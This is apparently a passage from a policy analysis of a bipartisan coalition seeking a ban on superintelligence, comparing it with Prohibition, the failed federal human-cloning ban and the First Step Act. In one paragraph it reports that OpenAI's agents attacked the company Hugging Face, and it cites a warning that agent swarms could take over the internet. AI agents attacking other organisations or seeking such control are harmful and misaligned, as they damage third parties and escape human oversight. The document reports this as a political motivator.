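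Humans First tries to avoid choosing between Trump and its cause. Barron said its leaders had been loyal from the beginning and that the president would eventually "understand what the base of his party wants". People familiar with the administration told Axios that nobody in the group had any influence there. If that is true, Humans First can affect Trump only through his voters.

### Whether to accept help from frontier labs

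Some companies that a ban would stop now offer to help the safety movement, whose members disagree about whether to accept. If Guardrails Alliance succeeds in making AI money a political liability, for example, candidates will also be afraid of the money Anthropic gives to Public First Action.

One argument for accepting help from the AI industry is that employees of frontier labs can see what unreleased models do. Lawmakers are also more likely to believe a warning from people who profit from the technology. Sam Altman wrote in September that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness", and asked the government for help with international coordination. A senator could quote that to colleagues who say that only enemies of American industry want an agreement with China. Accepting help would also make it harder for the industry to unite against the coalition.

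The first argument against taking an AI lab's money is that the labs' leaders have different aims. Altman and Dario Amodei want to slow the development of more powerful AI, not stop it. A group that depended on a lab's money would have a reason to ask only for testing. Taking the money would also confirm the suspicion, which Johnston found in many of the attacks, that safety campaigns exist to entrench OpenAI and Anthropic. Populists in both parties would find the money especially hard to defend, because attacking rich technology companies is most of what they agree on.

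Refusing company money only partly solves the problem. Moskovitz has both invested in Anthropic and funded AI safety charities, so a group that took only charitable grants could still face the charge. The cleanest rule for groups that want a ban is probably to use the labs' public statements and accept evidence from their employees, but refuse corporate donations. These groups would give up little now, since no lab is known to be paying for a campaign to ban superintelligence. The rule would be harder to follow if Anthropic offered several million dollars to defend state AI laws, an issue on which its interests overlap more with the coalition's.

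### What keeps the members together

Distrust of corporate power is the strongest thing the members share. Sanders and Bannon both attack "oligarchs", and Kremer says that big technology companies have "built a moat around the White House". Michael Toscano of the conservative Institute for Family Studies told Semafor, in *Trump's AI agenda sails toward an iceberg of bipartisan populist fury*, that Sacks was a representative of Big Tech "whose interests are fundamentally misaligned with the base". This distrust predates the coalition and would persist through an uneventful year in AI. But it could lead members to demand higher taxes or a break-up of the companies instead of a ban. Republican officials also have a reason to resist it, because a turn against AI would, Leicht argues in *AI & Jobs*, break up the alliance between Trump's movement and the conservative part of the technology industry.

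The 2025 statement also helps because it requires no shared doctrine. Allen can reject the researchers' forecasts of doom and still support the same demand. This works as long as the demand stays short, but the statement doesn't help members choose between a treaty and an embargo.

New incidents and insider warnings add urgency. Coxon's resignation thread had more than 173 million views by late September, and came two months after OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face. Amodei cited that attack when he warned that a similar swarm of agents might be able to take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. If he is right, members will have a much stronger reason to put aside their differences, but if the period passes quietly, opponents will cite the forecast against them. Incidents also provoke opponents, as their attacks after Coxon's resignation showed, so they may keep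 the alliance busy without making it more united.

### Which splits matter for blocking

The disagreement over China does serious harm to the coalition when it seeks a ban, but almost none when it defends state AI laws. A senator can vote against preemption without having a view on a treaty with Xi or on whether a ban should be permanent or conditional. The coalition also doesn't need a new department or an order from Trump to keep a law that California already has. Working together is socially easier too, because a union and a conservative group can lobby different senators against the same bill without ever appearing together. The break-up of Humans First into two halves did little damage to the defense of state laws.

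Differences in priorities threaten the coalition's ability to block preemption, because that is the fight in which a member can most easily be won over with concessions. If the next Senate fight is as close as the 2025 one was before its last day, a deal that satisfied bereaved parents and performers might decide it, even if every other member stayed loyal. Megan Garcia has refused to trade, but the others could still accept a deal, and the White House has already shown what it would offer them.

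## Earlier left-right campaigns on alcohol, human cloning and prison reform

Americans who disagree about most things have campaigned together before. One alliance put a ban on alcohol into the Constitution. Another failed to win a federal ban on human cloning, although hardly anyone in Congress defended the practice. A third, on prison reform, persuaded Donald Trump to sign a law that had seemed unlikely given his campaign speeches.

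### How the Anti-Saloon League used a minority of voters

By 1893 the campaign against alcohol had hundreds of thousands of supporters and weak leadership. In Smithsonian magazine's *Wayne B. Wheeler*, the historian Daniel Okrent partly blames organisations that kept adding causes. The Woman's Christian Temperance Union also took up vegetarianism and public ownership of utilities, and the Prohibition Party had a policy on the post office. The Anti-Saloon League, founded that year in Ohio, wanted only to abolish alcohol.

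The League ran no candidates of its own. It backed politicians of either party who voted "dry", meaning for restrictions on alcohol, and campaigned against those who voted "wet". It did not care whether they drank in private, according to Humanities' *Going Dry* (2011). Wayne Wheeler, who became the League's chief strategist, said he worked the way party bosses did, "with minorities". A dry minority lost a referendum on alcohol, but it could decide a close election between two candidates. A candidate who would otherwise lose 52% to 48% wins if slightly more than 2% of voters switch sides over a single issue.

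In Ohio, the Anti-Saloon League opposed 70 sitting state legislators, nearly half the total, and all 70 lost. In 1905 it campaigned against the Republican governor, Myron Herrick, who had insisted on changes to the League's bill before signing it. The League's Wayne Wheeler obtained a letter in which the brewers' association asked its members to help Herrick quietly, and he sent thousands of copies to churches on the Sunday before the vote. Herrick lost, while every other Republican running statewide won.

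The coalition against superintelligence is in nearly the opposite position. It has majority support in polls, but nobody has shown that even 2% of voters would abandon their party over the issue. Guardrails Alliance has copied the League's tactic of punishing hostile candidates, but it uses advertisements, whereas Wheeler had committed voters. The Future of Life Institute is a charity, so it cannot oppose candidates.

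### The brewers' money and the government's

Alcohol was the country's fifth-largest industry when the ban took effect, and the brewers spent heavily on politics, often in secret. In 1916 a federal grand jury indicted about 100 Pennsylvania brewing companies and the United States Brewers' Association for illegal spending on federal elections. They pleaded guilty and paid a fine of $1 million, according to Infoplease's *Women's Suffrage*, an account by suffragists who regarded the brewers as enemies. The association also courted groups that tended to vote dry through a "Barley Campaign", according to Lamme's *The Brewers' Battle Against Prohibition, 1909-1919*.

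The League was also well funded, so its campaign was not a case of volunteers defeating a rich industry. John D. Rockefeller and tens of thousands of churches gave it money, and before the 1916 elections it spent the equivalent of more than $50 million (in 2010 dollars) on politics in a single year.

The federal government's dependence on liquor taxes was probably the brewers' best protection. Until 1913 these taxes supplied as much as 40% of federal revenue. The League helped western populists ratify the amendment allowing a national income tax, and within months it announced that it would seek a constitutional ban on alcohol. An economist writing in Mises Wire says the income tax brought in two thirds of federal revenue by 1920, and argues that this money finally let Congress give in to the prohibitionists. Repeal fits the same explanation, since the Depression shrank income tax receipts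 and Franklin Roosevelt promised in 1932 that legal beer alone would bring the treasury hundreds of millions of dollars.

The federal government could come to depend on a tax on AI in this way, though it does not now. If Congress passed the "tech tax" that the American Federation of Teachers wants, teachers' pensions would partly depend on the industry's growth, and legislators would have a new reason to vote against a ban.

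### A war, a strict definition and repeal

The League's allies had little in common. The social worker Jane Addams saw what drink did to the urban poor. The Ku Klux Klan hated the immigrants who drank in the cities, while the Industrial Workers of the World, a radical union, thought employers benefited when workers were drunk. Campaigners for women's suffrage shared many supporters with the drys, and some industrialists and African-American leaders also joined. They could work together without a joint programme because the League asked them only to support dry laws and dry candidates.

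The campaign against alcohol won dry laws in towns first, then in states. By 1913 nearly half the country's area was dry, and Congress overrode President Taft's veto of a law that barred shipments of alcohol into dry states. That law used federal power to protect the strictest state laws, the reverse of what preemption would do to state AI laws. In December 1914 the House voted 197 to 190 for a constitutional amendment, short of the two thirds it needed. After the 1916 elections, 23 states had some form of dry law.

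State laws would be a less useful step toward a ban on superintelligence than they were toward Prohibition. A dry county could reduce drinking within its borders even if the next county stayed wet, but a state that banned superintelligence would gain almost no safety if the developer moved its training to another state.

Humanities judges that Prohibition would probably have failed without the First World War. The drys said that grain should feed soldiers and that brewers with German names were disloyal. Wheeler secretly instigated a Senate investigation of the National German-American Alliance, a civic group that opposed Prohibition. The hearings revealed that brewers largely funded the group and that beer money had secretly been used to buy newspapers. Congress had sent the amendment to the states in late 1917, and Nebraska completed ratification on 16 January 1919 as the 36th state to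 approve it.

Industries that hide their political spending are still vulnerable to this kind of exposure. But foreign rivalry now works against the people who want a ban. Prohibitionists accused the alcohol industry of serving Germany in 1918, whereas in 2026 pro-AI groups have accused opponents of data centres of serving China.

The amendment banned "intoxicating liquors" without defining them. The Volstead Act, which Congress passed to enforce it, set the limit at half a percent of alcohol and so covered ordinary beer. The act's severity surprised many of the amendment's supporters, though it let people keep liquor they already owned and exempted medicinal liquor and communion wine. By the mid-1920s anyone in a large coastal city could find a drink, and New York's police commissioner estimated that the city had 32,000 illegal bars.

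The alliance broke up after it won Prohibition. *Humanities* describes how the language of social reform that had attracted allies gave way to attacks on immigrants and Catholics. By the 1928 presidential election the League's audience was Republican, according to Citizendium's *Anti-Saloon League*, so its threat to swing votes between the parties had lost much of its force. Many women campaigned for repeal, which came on 5 December 1933.

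For the superintelligence coalition, the Volstead Act is the most useful warning. The legal definition of superintelligence will determine whether people who signed a short statement still recognise the policy they supported. A ban should be easier to enforce than Prohibition, at least at first, because very few organisations can train a frontier model, while anyone can ferment fruit. But it would also have to work far better, because it could fail completely if one developer got around it. Drinking fell at first under Prohibition even though many people broke the law.

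### Why Congress never banned human cloning

In February 1997, scientists in Scotland announced that they had cloned a sheep, Dolly. They had removed the nucleus of an egg, replaced it with one from an adult sheep's cell, and implanted the resulting embryo in another ewe. With human cells, the same technique could have two uses. Reproductive cloning would implant the embryo to produce a child. Research cloning, also called therapeutic cloning, would destroy the embryo to extract stem cells for developing treatments.

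Reproductive cloning had almost no defenders. In a Time/CNN poll cited at a 2001 U.S. Senate hearing, 90% of Americans called cloning human beings a bad idea. In January 2002 the National Academies, which advise the government on science, recommended banning reproductive cloning. Johnson and Williams (2006) report in *Human Cloning* that the academies wanted a review after five years, but only if there were strong new evidence of safety and a national dialogue suggested that a review was warranted. These conditions closely resemble the two in the 2025 statement on superintelligence.

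The fight was over research cloning, which abortion opponents wanted to ban because they believed embryos deserved the same protection as people. Some supporters of abortion rights on the left joined them. The women's health activist Judy Norsigian and the biologist Stuart Newman testified for the full ban and explained in *Ban Human Cloning Right Now* (2001) why they had sided with "antichoice conservatives". Some feminists feared that companies would exploit women for profit, and environmentalists and critics of biotechnology feared a commercial market in genetically designed children. The Foundation on Economic Trends' *Anti-Cloning Initiative* (2021) records that 64 progressive leaders, academics and activists supported legislation against both research and reproductive cloning.

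The allies against human cloning kept some distance from each other. National Journal's *Cloning Begets Diverse Factions* (2002) describes three groups that coordinated by email and in small meetings. The anti-abortion organisations publicly played down their role so that the left-wing groups could approach liberal senators. Most of the left-wing groups wanted only a moratorium on research cloning, though they supported a ban on cloned births. The arrangement seems to have worked better than a shared organisation would have, and nobody had to defend an ally's views on abortion.

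Biotechnology companies, universities, scientists and patients' organisations took the other side. In the first half of 2001 the industry's trade group, BIO, spent $1.63 million on lobbying, about four times the $418,000 spent by the National Right to Life Committee, according to National Journal's *Lobbyists Line Up Over Cloning* (2001). BIO also lobbied on patents, taxes and drug approval, so the gap on cloning alone may have been smaller. BIO's president thought the patients' groups were more influential than the industry. Senators met people with diabetes, paralysis and Parkinson's disease who hoped research cloning would help them, and some senators had relatives with the same conditions.

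The House voted on both a full ban on human cloning and a narrower one on 31 July 2001. It passed the full ban, sponsored by Florida Republican Dave Weldon, by 265 to 162. *Odd Mix of Activists Stands Together against Cloning* (Willing, 2001) reported that scientists who broke it could face ten years in prison and a $1 million fine. The narrower bill, which banned only reproductive cloning, lost by 249 to 178, Coghill reported. Almost every member may therefore have voted that day for at least one ban on cloned births.

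The mixed coalition probably did not decide the House vote. National Journal credited the left-wing lobbyists with the votes of almost 20 Democrats who supported abortion rights, while the Center for Genetics and Society's *Failure to Pass Federal Cloning legislation, 1997-2003* counted 12 liberal Democrats. The center belonged to the coalition, so it had no reason to understate the number. Even if 20 members had switched sides, the bill would have passed by 245 to 182. The coalition needed its liberal members more in the Senate, where opponents could demand 60 votes.

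In the Senate, Sam Brownback, a Kansas Republican, and Mary Landrieu, a Louisiana Democrat, sponsored the full ban. Edward Kennedy and Dianne Feinstein, both Democrats, sponsored a ban on reproductive cloning that expressly allowed research. In the spring of 2002 each bill seemed a few votes short of a majority. Tom Daschle, the majority leader, offered a vote on Brownback's bill, then one on Kennedy's. Brownback refused because he feared that if his bill lost, its supporters would vote for Kennedy's to pass something, according to California Healthline's *Proposed Cloning Bans ‘Appear Dead’ in Senate, Passage Not Likely Anytime Soon*.

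His refusal explains most of the deadlock. Brownback preferred no law to one that approved research cloning, and Kennedy preferred no law to one that banned it. Each could stop the other's bill, so no law passed, although both men wanted to ban cloned births. Both sides considered compromises that June. Brownback and Landrieu tested support for a moratorium, and two senators who favoured research considered stricter controls on it, but the two sides remained too far apart to agree.

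The House passed the full ban again on 27 February 2003, by 241 to 155. It rejected a narrower ban, which would have expired after ten years, by 231 to 174. Supporters of the full ban argued that a partial one would be impossible to enforce, according to the Congressional Research Service (2003). The argument had some merit, because inspectors would have trouble preventing someone from implanting a cloned embryo once laboratories could legally make them. The Senate again did not vote.

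Human cloning was one of the 98 issues in Frank Baumgartner's study of lobbying. The project's *Case Overview, Human Cloning* notes that supporters of research cloning were more content with the stalemate than opponents were. President Bush had promised to veto any bill that permitted research cloning, but it remained legal without a new law. The industry had already shown in 1998 that it had little need for the narrower ban. It officially supported one, but the Center for Genetics and Society found that it made no effort to pass the bill after the Senate blocked the full ban.

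*Cloning Policy in the United States* (The New Atlantis, 2015) reported that there was still no federal law against human cloning. Some states had passed bans, and the Food and Drug Administration claimed the authority to stop attempts to clone a child, though some legal scholars doubted that it had this authority. Nobody has proved that a cloned child has ever been born.

The bill by Sanders and Casar risks a similar deadlock because it pairs the ban with a much broader pause. A senator who wants only the ban might vote against the package, while a campaigner who thinks a ban cannot work without the pause might reject a bill that contained only the ban. The argument about enforcement is also much the same, since a company allowed to keep training larger models is hard to stop just short of superintelligence. Sponsors could reduce this risk by agreeing beforehand to support the narrower ban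 if the package fails. They should also watch whether companies that endorse modest rules as an alternative to a ban keep lobbying for those rules after the ban fails.

Greater urgency might not end such a dispute. In 1998 Kennedy told the Senate that there was no need to act at once, because cloning a human being "cannot be done yet". By 2001 two teams had announced that they would try, and few people still called the prospect distant. Yet the two sides mostly kept disagreeing about research.

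### How the First Step Act passed

Conservatives and liberals who wanted shorter prison sentences had worked together for several years before Trump took office. In 2015 Koch Industries and the American Civil Liberties Union joined the same campaign for criminal justice reform, and senators introduced a bipartisan sentencing bill. President Obama supported reform, but no bill reached him, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Behind the surprising surge of hope for US criminal justice reform*. When Trump won in 2016 after a campaign full of tough talk about crime, many advocates thought they had lost their chance.

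The members had different reasons for wanting reform. The Daily Signal, a conservative outlet, praised the eventual law as a victory for limited government, individual freedom and public safety. Liberals wanted to undo sentences they considered unjust, and many hoped to end mass imprisonment. Both sides could support shorter sentences for some drug offences and better preparation for release.

In May 2018 the House voted 360 to 59 for a version of the First Step Act that dealt mainly with prison conditions and programmes. Senate supporters of broader reform insisted on changes to sentencing too. The Marshall Project's *Is the First Step Act Real Reform* (2018) quoted one of them arguing that the states with the largest falls in crime had changed both their prisons and their sentences. Negotiators then added some sentencing provisions from the earlier bill, and Trump endorsed the result in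 November. Jared Kushner, his son-in-law and adviser, had championed reform inside the White House.

Opposition came mainly from politicians who favoured long sentences, not from a threatened industry. Tom Cotton, an Arkansas Republican, led the resistance in the Senate. Mitch McConnell, the majority leader, seemed sympathetic to him but eventually allowed a vote because of the bill's broad support, according to The New Republic's *The Criminal-Justice Reform Bill Is Both Historic and Disappointing*. The main risk for senators was probably that opponents would blame them for a crime committed by someone released early. The president's endorsement and the support of more than 100 former federal prosecutors made that attack less dangerous. The bill passed the Senate by 87 to 12 and the House by 358 to 36, and Trump signed it on 21 December.

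Liberals gave up more. The law covered only federal prisoners, a small minority of people in American prisons and jails. It shortened some mandatory minimum sentences without abolishing them. A third serious drug offence, for example, now carried at least 25 years instead of life, but most people already serving the old sentences did not benefit. The Intercept (2018) reported that Kamala Harris, then a senator, voted for the bill and called it "a compromise of a compromise". Conservatives who had wanted only prison programmes had to accept shorter sentences and risk looking soft on crime.

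The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) reported that some people on the left accused Van Jones, a television host who campaigned for the bill, of cosying up to the administration. Union leaders who share a stage with Steve Bannon face the same complaint. Jones could point to prisoners who would go home sooner, but the union leaders' association with Bannon has not yet produced a law.

The law remained in force after much of the enthusiasm for it had faded. Five years after it passed, the Brennan Center, which supports reform, expected fear of crime to dominate the 2024 election. Some conservatives still defended the act. The Washington Examiner's *First steps, second terms* cited a reoffending rate of 9.8% among prisoners released under it. The White House had put the rate for all federal inmates at 38% within five years. The two figures are not comparable, because the act denied many of its benefits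 to prisoners judged more dangerous and some of those released under it had been free for less than five years.

Trump changed his position on prisons, so his opposition to AI rules may not be final. But his allies lost little when he signed the First Step Act. Progress Pond, a political blog, cites the political scientist David Karol's argument that such conversions rarely work when they would harm an organised group within the party. Environmentalists met this obstacle when they asked evangelicals to support action on climate change, because Republicans had ties to energy companies. AI donors, including OpenAI's president, now have a similar place in Trump's party, so a ban on superintelligence looks more like climate policy than prison reform.

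Narrowing the demand would also weaken a superintelligence ban more than it weakens prison reform. A law that helps a tenth of prisoners achieves roughly a tenth of what a law helping all of them would, but a ban that applied to only a tenth of the companies able to build superintelligence would achieve almost nothing. The coalition can safely give up the "corporate death penalty" or a new cabinet department, but not coverage of every capable developer.

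### Where the likeness fails

| | Alcohol | Human cloning | Prison reform | Superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the law would stop or change | A product millions of people used | A procedure nobody had completed | Federal sentences and prison rules | A system nobody has built |
| What opposing businesses could lose | The brewers' and distillers' whole trade | A line of research | Little | A central goal of some of the largest companies |
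| The president | Had no formal role in the amendment | Supported the full ban | Supported the bill | Opposes a ban |
| Whether other countries had to comply | No | Only to prevent cloning abroad | No | Yes |
| Result | Ban in force from 1920 to 1933 | No federal ban | Law passed in 2018 | No law so far |

Brewers fought Prohibition for their survival and lost, so an industry with everything to lose can still be beaten. But the country's largest companies were in steel, oil and railways, and some industrialists supported Prohibition. In 2001, only one American company, Advanced Cell Technology, had announced plans to derive stem cells from cloned human embryos. The president of BIO, the biotechnology trade group, thought an anti-cloning law might interfere with the plans of about 45 members, most of which had other products or research to fall back on. Unlike the earlier coalitions, the one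 against superintelligence has to stop what several of the world's richest companies are openly trying to build, and no large industry has yet taken its side.

The earlier campaigns also had more time. Members of Congress had proposed a ban on alcohol in nearly every session since 1876, and its supporters could lose for 40 years and still try again. Prison reformers could wait for a different president. The deadlock over cloning did little visible harm, partly because reproductive cloning was dangerous and had no large market. A similar deadlock over superintelligence would leave well-funded companies free to keep trying to build it.

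Prohibitionists and prison reformers did not need a rival government's cooperation. Smugglers brought alcohol across the Canadian border, but each barrel did limited damage. Cloning is a closer precedent for superintelligence because governments tried to write a treaty. In December 2001 the UN General Assembly set up a committee to consider a convention against reproductive cloning, and countries soon split in the same way as Congress. The United States and more than 40 others sponsored a text against all human cloning. China, Britain, Japan and 11 others sponsored a rival text that would have banned reproductive cloning and let each country decide on cloning for research. In November 2003 a UN committee voted 80 to 79 to postpone the question, according to the United Nations' *Ad Hoc Committee on an International Convention against the Reproductive Cloning*.

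In March 2005 the General Assembly adopted a nonbinding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. It called on countries to prohibit all forms of human cloning that were incompatible with human dignity and the protection of human life. China and Britain voted against it. The campaigners therefore lost a treaty, as well as a federal law, over the scope of the ban. China's support for the narrower text suggests that it might consider a treaty limited to superintelligence even if it rejected a wider pause on advanced AI. But China had little to lose by giving up cloned children, whereas its government and companies may believe that giving up superintelligence would mean conceding a contest with the United States.
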